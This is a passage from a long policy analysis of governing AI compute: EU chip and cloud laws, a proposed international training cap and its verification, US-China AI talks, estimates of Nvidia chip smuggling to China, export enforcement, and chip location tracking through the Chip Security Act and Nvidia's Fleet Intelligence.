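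A government may have power over where compute is located but little over who owns it or who supplies the chips, or the reverse. If Microsoft runs Nvidia chips in Frankfurt, the compute is in Germany, but the owner and the chip supplier are both American. German officials can inspect the building and regulate its electricity, but they can't guarantee the next delivery of chips, and an American court can give orders to Microsoft's headquarters.

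Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined nine leading cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. They found that AI compute is concentrated in a few regions and a handful of providers and runs almost entirely on one company's chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Their survey of public clouds leaves out the private clusters of companies and governments, so it reflects what a customer can rent more than what a state could commandeer. Still, the findings are evidence against treating a data centre's location as proof of control.

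It also complicates the case for divided control. Asking the three questions shows that many countries have partial control, but the answers to the second and third are very often American.

### The European Union

The EU's one commanding position in the stack is ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. EU law provides a common list of sensitive goods, but national governments issue the export licences, so the Dutch government, rather than Brussels, decides whether ASML may export a machine. Authority over SWIFT, which is also based in Europe, is similarly divided.

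Elsewhere the EU depends on others. It makes less than 10% of the world's chips and relies on foreign suppliers for the most advanced ones, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). Alliancy gives a slightly higher share, 10.5% in 2025, up from 8.9% in 2021. The Chips Act of 2023 was supposed to help raise the share to 20% by 2030, but the EU's auditors projected only 11.7%. The largest planned factory, Intel's in Magdeburg, fell through even though Germany had promised €9.9 billion in subsidies, according to Clubic's *Puces électroniques, commandes publiques, usines accélérées… La nouvelle stratégie industrielle de l’Europe*.

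Europe depends heavily on foreign companies for cloud computing. European companies' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign hyperscalers hold over 70%, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission is concerned that foreign laws may require these hyperscalers to hand over European data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their services.

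On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed two laws in response. Neither is yet in force.

**Chips Act 2.0** would replace the 2023 law. It would support chip design and packaging as well as factories, and let public buyers of critical systems consider where components come from. The Commission could also demand information from companies outside a crisis, which the 2023 law does not allow. This is the most relevant change for observing the hardware stack. Parliament and the member states hope to agree on a text by the second quarter of 2027, according to OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026), but they have not yet agreed on funding. In December 2026, the Committee of the Regions, an advisory body, called the planned funding from 2028 inadequate and asked for a separate chip budget. It also warned against concentrating only on the most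 advanced chips, since Europe's established strengths lie elsewhere.

**The Cloud and AI Development Act** would aim to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It would also grade cloud services for public bodies by how independent they are of foreign control. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* describes the four levels:

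1. The provider stores and processes data on infrastructure in the EU.
2. The provider also demonstrates independence from foreign countries and discloses its software supply chain.
3. The provider is under EU ownership and control, and its staff meet citizenship criteria, although the Commission may recognise some foreign providers.
4. The provider has full control of its software supply chain, without foreign interference.

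The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need the fourth level. National governments would assess which level each service needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the law presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. They warned that providers could go "label shopping" among member states and asked for common standards and accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Their draft is not Parliament's final position, and the target for adoption is late 2027.

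Critics disagree on whether the proposal is too weak or too strict. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence, partly because it treats reliance on foreign providers as a question of information security. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) thinks the proposal's highest levels require too much, arguing that no provider of large AI workloads can credibly promise that foreign governments and supply chains will never affect its service.

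Both criticisms may be right. A rule strict enough to exclude American influence would exclude nearly every service that runs on American accelerators. Admitting those services leaves the dependence in place, as with the "sovereign" AI cloud that Deutsche Telekom is building with Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products from American companies can increase local control over infrastructure and data but often only rearrange the dependence.

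Even if it succeeded, the EU would not be able to limit the whole stack either. The Commission hopes that European providers will have 30% of the European cloud market by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. That would make Europe harder to cut off, but it would give Brussels no authority over a data centre in Texas or Guizhou. Both laws are also mainly meant to increase compute in Europe, not cap it.

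### Why dependence can be unequal

Supporters of the American position reasonably reply that a state does not need to control every layer to limit the others, because a chip needs all of its essential inputs. Companies in several countries must cooperate to make a B300, but a government that can withhold one irreplaceable input can stop production. The division of the stack therefore gives several governments a veto.

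The Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States can each block part of the chip supply chain, but these vetoes are unequal. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, TSMC could keep making chips for some time with its existing machines. Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips much sooner, but only by shutting down its most important industry and angering the United States, which it relies on for defence. The United States can deny a customer Nvidia-designed chips. It can also stop foreign factories that depend on American tools from supplying that customer, as it did when it cut Huawei off from TSMC.

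Farrell and Newman are closer to this reply than to the view that power is evenly spread. They argued against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected global networks to have many hubs and to become less lopsided over time. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the power in question as a bargaining advantage that comes from position in a network, and such an advantage can be large without amounting to control.

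The reply is much more convincing about constraining the stack than about observing it. Washington's power to cut Huawei off did not by itself reveal that TSMC was making Huawei dies again. Nor can a government use a veto over one input to locate a chip that has left the factory or identify the person renting it.

A veto over chips or chipmaking machines also works better against China than as a worldwide limit. The United States has the strongest veto, but it also hosts most of the world's AI compute, which a worldwide limit would have to cover. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory slow the American build-out by withholding chips or machines, but either would face a far stronger partner and bear much of the cost itself. A limit on American compute would realistically have to come from Washington or from governments acting together.

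## The case that only an agreement between governments could

A government that limits its own AI companies can't be sure that its rivals will do the same, and it can't inspect their data centres without their consent. Some researchers conclude that governments could monitor and limit the whole hardware stack only if they act together, and only while a few factories make nearly all the chips.

Peter Barnett sets out this view in detail in *The Closing Window* (2026). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett thinks governments could currently restrain AI development if they judged the risks unacceptable, but that they may lose this ability without noticing.

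### The regime

The regime, which Barnett adapts from a 2025 proposal for an international agreement, has six parts:

- States prohibit training runs above an agreed number of operations.
- Owners move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses those chips for prohibited training or tampers with them.
- Governments track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
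- Governments restrict research that would undermine the cap, such as work on training one model across many distant sites.
- Each state lets the others verify all of this.

Developers could go on running existing models. The cap applies to training because training requires far more hardware in one place. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch even small clusters. Deleting the model would not remove that need, because even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and no state could prove to the others that it had kept no copy.

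Barnett's regime covers fabrication and deployment but puts no limit on finance. His paper treats investment mainly as a political obstacle, since investors who have paid for data centres expecting continued progress will oppose a halt.

He argues that states should act jointly because a state that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and because a dangerous system built in any country would threaten all of them. Since the United States and China lead in AI and are also the strongest powers, he thinks they could reach an agreement and bring in their allies.

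Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the same institute, accept that the United States might be able to control frontier development without an agreement, at least in the short term. It would have to keep its lead through strict export controls, protect American models from theft, and regulate development at home. This is close to the American position, except that Washington would also have to limit its own companies.

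### What verification would establish

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer in 2023. An inspector who recorded every AI chip leaving those plants would know how many new ones existed and who first received them. Shipments of high-bandwidth memory could provide a second count. Neither count would include chips sold before inspections began or show where a chip went after its first delivery.

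Each government would then declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This would establish that the declared chips were where the government said they were, but it would not rule out an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. If factories had shipped ten million chips and inspectors could find only 9.7 million, the parties would know that 300,000 were missing, even without knowing where to look. Location checks built into new chips could reduce the number of visits.

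Neither count shows what the chips are doing. Software can recognise AI training from signals such as power draw and network traffic, and Ansari cites 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But that result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the training.

Scher and Thiergart consider "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what each chip did and inspectors check the record, partly by re-running some of the work on a computer that both sides trust. The operator has to show that the time inspectors have not verified is too short for a prohibited run.

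An H100's peak 16-bit speed is roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it sustains 40% of that, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors who verified 95% of them would leave 44 million unverified, too few for the run. But two such sites could combine their unverified hours to get 88 million, which is enough. If the cap were 10<sup>25</sup> operations, inspectors would have to verify more than 99% of the chip-hours at even a single site to rule out a run that large.

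Another method would limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow links to the outside. The group could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange the much larger volumes of data that a big training run normally needs. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code. If states trusted none of these methods, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but users would lose the services those chips provided.

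### What governments could use now

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the main ones.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection; cloud companies' usage and billing records; rough monitoring of electricity use; recognition of training where the operator cooperates; analysis of trade data |
| Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | A registry of chips; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software |
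| Needs research and development | Chips that count their own operations; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; tamper-resistant processors that supervise AI chips; off-switches in hardware |
| Idea only | Training runs that cannot start until several governments approve them cryptographically |

Most of the methods that would best help a treaty are in the lower half of the table. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Chip production may be less concentrated by then.

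In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about supervising processors. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed these devices as needing research.

Scher and Thiergart's main answer to the shortage of technology is that inspectors can often take its place. An agreement could therefore start soon, but the less the equipment can do, the more access each government has to give its rivals.

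The equipment also doesn't have to be impossible to defeat. Ansari compares the right standard to the one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for evidence of tampering with nuclear material. A state with a good laboratory could break the protections on a few chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because every chip in the batch would have it.

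### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and thinks most would be difficult or almost impossible to reverse. One is the spread of hardware. He argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that stock, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two weeks if linked together. Smuggled chips alone may already amount to 3% of the stock, although they are probably not all in one place.

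A government that expected a cap could also buy chips in advance and hide them. Serious negotiations might therefore encourage the stockpiling that would defeat an agreement.

Barnett wants governments to keep chip production concentrated, partly through export controls on chipmaking machines. But Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls speed up innovation in the rival country, much as American restrictions strengthened Beijing's case for making its own chips. The policy could therefore make chip production less concentrated, and it would antagonise the government whose cooperation the regime needs most.

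Distributed training would weaken the link between large training runs and large buildings. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, or numerical settings, across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. In case it can, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for hidden runs. Most of these measures would bring more people and businesses under surveillance.

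Barnett considers a refusal of inspections reversible, because leaders can change their minds. But nobody can take back a published training method or a widely copied model. He also says nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early. Acting early is prudent if the danger is as great as he thinks, but his claim that the window is closing is hard to test without knowing where those points are.

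### How a fixed cap erodes

Even if governments found every large cluster, a cap would weaken as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which compounds to a factor of 9 to 3,600 over two years.

Suppose governments cap training at 10<sup>26</sup> operations because they think models above that size are dangerous. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so they would take about eight years to reach the cap.

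| | Operations for the same ability | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| When the cap begins | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 8 years |
| Two years later, at 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 320 days |
| Two years later, at 60 times a year | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 19 hours |

The regime's prospects depend heavily on which estimate is more accurate. At the slow rate, governments could probably keep up by lowering the cap every year and inspecting smaller sites. At the fast rate, a single server with eight H100s could do the same work in about 100 days if it had enough memory, and inspectors could not visit every such server.

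Developers can also build a model with a given ability without a large training run of their own. They can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or adapt an existing model using typically less than 1% of its original training compute. A lower cap would catch more of this work but also more harmless research.

Barnett's regime restricts research for this reason, and he thinks restraint would last only a few months without such limits. But restricting research means governing ideas, which Sastry and colleagues considered much harder than governing chips. Inspectors could conceivably interview leading researchers regularly while few people can advance the frontier, but interviews would be much less useful if AI research were automated.

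### Objections to the regime

Rivals may refuse inspection. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He admits that leaders are unlikely to accept similar measures for AI today, but thinks they might if they saw the alternative as a race to catastrophe. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a data centre, unlike a missile base, may hold the secrets of hundreds of client companies.

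Governments would probably try to exempt military sites. An exempt site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month, so an exemption with no limit on chips would defeat the cap. Barnett thinks satellite images, supply-chain records and analysis of power supplies could partly replace inspections. Factory records might at least show how many chips had gone to the armed forces. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which could expose a secret programme that cameras could not detect.

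Many people also dispute that restraint is desirable. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Countries that import chips may see the regime as a way to preserve American dominance, especially if it let foreigners disable their hardware. Critics also worry about civil liberties, because a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a registry of chips.

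Barnett replies that his immediate proposals would not halt anything and would cost relatively little. But some would restrict people at once. He would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. A country that wants its own hardware would give something up even if no government ever imposed a cap.

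### The US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions chips, data centres or inspections.

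The incident channel would work more like a hotline than a verification system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason to use it would be that an AI agent had broken into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. McGuire, who supports export controls, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

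Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

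The two governments still disagree about hardware. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule on rented chips, which Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi did call for coordination against AI's safety risks, but the measures announced so far fall short even of Barnett's suggested first step, in which the two governments would tell each other where their major AI data centres are. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

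## Following chips after they are sold

A chip can move after its first buyer takes delivery, which is a problem for both American export controls and any future treaty. Treaty inspectors could at least start from a count at the factory, whereas the US government has to use sellers' records, customs data, tips and occasional visits to work out where American-designed chips go. The best public measure of how well it does this is the number of chips that reached China despite the controls.

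### Estimating what got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, a median of chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would be a secondary source of China's computing power at the low end of that range, but would exceed legal imports and domestic production combined at the high end. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

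A smuggled chip leaves the legitimate supply chain somewhere outside China and then passes to a user inside China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and it estimates total smuggling separately from each step.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI lists allegations from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025. The list's 12 entries, the smallest of which involves six chips, total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two entries, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI then adjusts the total downward for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and upward for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

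The resale estimate relies on reporters who talked to sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The next month the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI multiplies a plausible number of vendors (38 to 150 for 2024, and 20 to 200 for 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, usually between about 200 and 12,000. It then scales the result up to include the roughly 18% of smuggled chips that it assumes never pass through such sellers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The assumed volume per vendor spans a sixtyfold range, so the method can give only an order of magnitude.

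Epoch AI combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the diversion estimate, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods differ in their errors. Both methods use some of the same cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

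Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100e in total, lower than Epoch AI's total mainly because he assumed that fewer of the chips were recent models. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

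### How much smuggling comes to light

The largest unknown is the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has appeared in a public case. Epoch AI estimates in its main text that the rate is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, but a note to the same report gives an upper limit of 60%. If all 282,000 H100e in the known cases had reached China, the total diverted would be 282,000 H100e divided by the detection rate.

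| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 23% |
| 60% | 470,000 | 28% |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 48% |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 70% |

The last column is based on the assumption that China obtained about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. That figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the known cases amount to roughly a quarter of that supply.

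Simple division by the median detection rate of 25% gives 1.1 million H100e, about twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 530,000 diverted. The estimate is lower because Epoch AI discounts doubtful cases. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and takes about another 20% off the whole list for inaccurate reporting. As a rough approximation of the first two discounts, three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100e. Taking off 20% leaves about 150,000, and dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000, much closer to Epoch AI's median.

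Epoch AI based the 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that smuggling chips through companies resembles financial crime more than drug trafficking. That is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI also points out that detecting diversion is easier than intercepting it, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments. A high detection rate would therefore help the US government count the chips that had been diverted, but it would not show that the government could have stopped them.

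### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a Supermicro co-founder who sat on its board, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls the case the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. These are allegations, and the defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

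Even the indictment leaves it unclear how much hardware reached China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors say explicitly only that $510 million of servers did, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Prosecutors also allege that the main intermediary "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying, which a visit to its premises might have revealed. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company long before the indictment became public, so officials evidently knew more than outsiders did, but by then the alleged scheme had been running for some time.

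Megaspeed is a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs. Most of these appear to be recent models, so they amount to about 111,000 H100e. The reporting does not establish that these GPUs went to China. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a site, or at a site that Nvidia did not check.

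Whatever happened to the chips, the case shows how hard they are to follow. Finding the gap required both import records, which showed what had arrived but not where it was installed, and a physical count, which covered only the sites Nvidia checked. An inspection also guarantees little about where chips go afterward. One broker described an order worth about $120 million that was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still lists it as a diversion case.

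Trade statistics offer a check on smuggling that does not depend on prosecutors or reporters. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for servers and read the mismatch between them as a sign of smuggling. But the mismatch may have innocent causes, and it cannot simply be added to Epoch AI's list of cases, since some of the same servers may be in both.

### The agency that has to look

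BIS monitors exported goods through end-use checks, in which an official confirms that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where the exporter said they would be. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025. All but 54 took place after shipment. The checks covered every kind of product under BIS's rules, including aircraft parts and drones, so only some involved chips.

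Export control officers, whom BIS posts to American embassies and consulates, did about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 officers did 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, each did about 135, or more than two a week, often in several countries. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, told a House committee that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking for money to have 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) found a matching request for 40 more officers in the budget documents.

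| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Enforcement officials overseas |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million | 12 (June 2025) |
| 2026 | $122 million | 25 (July 2026) |
| 2027, requested | $301 million | 65 |

Congress may not provide all of this. The president's 2026 budget asked for 123% more for enforcement, and the actual increase was about 40%. For the agency as a whole, the administration asked for $303 million and Congress approved $235 million, according to Torres Trade Law. Kessler told the committee that the enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". Even if fully funded, his request would only take it from 299 positions to 669, which is far short of that.

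BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO. Most of the new money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent it mainly on controls against Russia and a new office for the security of communications technology, rather than on chips. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

Staff turnover at BIS is harder to establish. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter on the committee's website (2026) that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and she blamed this for delays at BIS. But that figure covers the whole department, of which BIS is a small part. Warren asked Kessler how many people had left BIS since January 2025, which suggests she had no figure for the agency itself.

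Penalties high enough to deter people could partly make up for a shortage of inspectors, but Peters (2026), the official in charge of enforcement at BIS, argued in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that current penalties are too low. He told a House subcommittee that the maximum financial penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If a quarter of violations led to a fine of twice the transaction's value, violators would pay, on average, half the value of the goods. Smuggled chips have sometimes sold in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so smugglers might treat fines alone as a business expense. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American courts can reach.

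### Checking location by signal delay

With so few inspectors, it would help if chips could report where they are. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to pass through data centre walls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes locating chips by the time a message takes to travel.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that identifies it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

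maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The chip is normally closer than that, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make a signal travel faster through fibre.

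The reply time places the chip somewhere within a circle around the landmark, and whether that circle excludes a given country depends on where the landmark is. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 kilometres from the nearest Chinese province, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark there rules out China. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not, because Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometres away. Checking locations near borders would require either landmarks close enough to the data centres to get much faster replies, or several landmarks with overlapping circles.

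Even a good reading does not show which building the chip is in, who owns it, or who is using it over a network. Anyone who copied the key out of a chip could also fake a reading by having another machine respond in its place. The hardest case may be a chip that does not respond at all. It may have failed, its owner may have switched it off or disconnected it, or it may be in China. Someone has to find out which, so BIS would still need its officers, though location checks would show them where to look.

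Cost is a weak objection to the method. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimate that the software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most about a tenth of BIS's enforcement budget for 2026. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks. The demonstration also suggests that the method could work on chips already in use if their owners installed the update.

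### The Chip Security Act

Since May 2025, members of Congress from both parties have been trying to require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced chips be trackable, and chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected diversion.

How much more officials could see under the bill depends on which method Commerce accepts. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. Company statements would be the cheapest and the weakest. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the official buyer was a front, and a front company would presumably sign a false statement too.

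Chipmakers resisted the bill on practical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The bill's original deadline of 180 days may still be too short. Major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, but one estimate is that an update using the keys already inside Nvidia's chips would take about six months.

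Nvidia's security objection is more serious, but it mostly doesn't apply to delay checks. In August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A delay check needs neither. The chip proves its identity and answers a message, so nobody gains the power to turn it off or read its data. The objection would apply fully to the remote off-switches that some treaty proposals include.

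The remaining concern is trust. Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips when the company made that statement, and foreign customers may dislike any American tracking, however limited. Critics of the bill worry that these customers would turn to Huawei, leaving Washington able to track only a shrinking share of the world's chips. This could matter in the long run, but for now Huawei produces so little computing power compared with Nvidia that most customers outside China could not switch.

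The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people, that leaders of both chambers had agreed to keep the act in the final version. The act was not yet law, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

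### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia was under political pressure over its dealings with Megaspeed and acted before Congress did. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a free software tool it introduced in 2025. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. It does this partly by measuring communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

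The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible. It also seems inconsistent with the objection about trust, because Fleet Intelligence collects more than a delay check would. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia markets it as a way for customers to map their GPUs around the world and monitor the condition of their systems. Customers may accept this more readily from a supplier than from a government, particularly since they can examine the tool's open-source code.

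The tool's coverage is still small. Nvidia says the tool monitors over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all of them are recent models, they account for little more than 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. The new requirement will raise the number, but it names only non-American neoclouds, not other buyers such as trading companies that take delivery of servers and resell them. It also does not cover chips from other designers.

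The requirement's effect also depends on the consequences for customers who do not comply. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could refuse further sales, which would threaten a neocloud that wants to grow but not a front company that plans to disappear after one large order.

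Export rules burden honest customers too. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules for the region add another layer of compliance for customers who have already passed background checks. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. If BIS did make approval easier for customers who used the tool, legitimate buyers would have a reason to install it, and BIS officers could spend more time on those who refused.

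## Controlling computing power rented across borders

Even a perfect location check would miss an important part of China's computing supply, because a company in Shenzhen can use a chip that stays in Kuala Lumpur. The company sends data and instructions over a network to a data centre, which keeps possession of the chip, runs the computation and returns the results.

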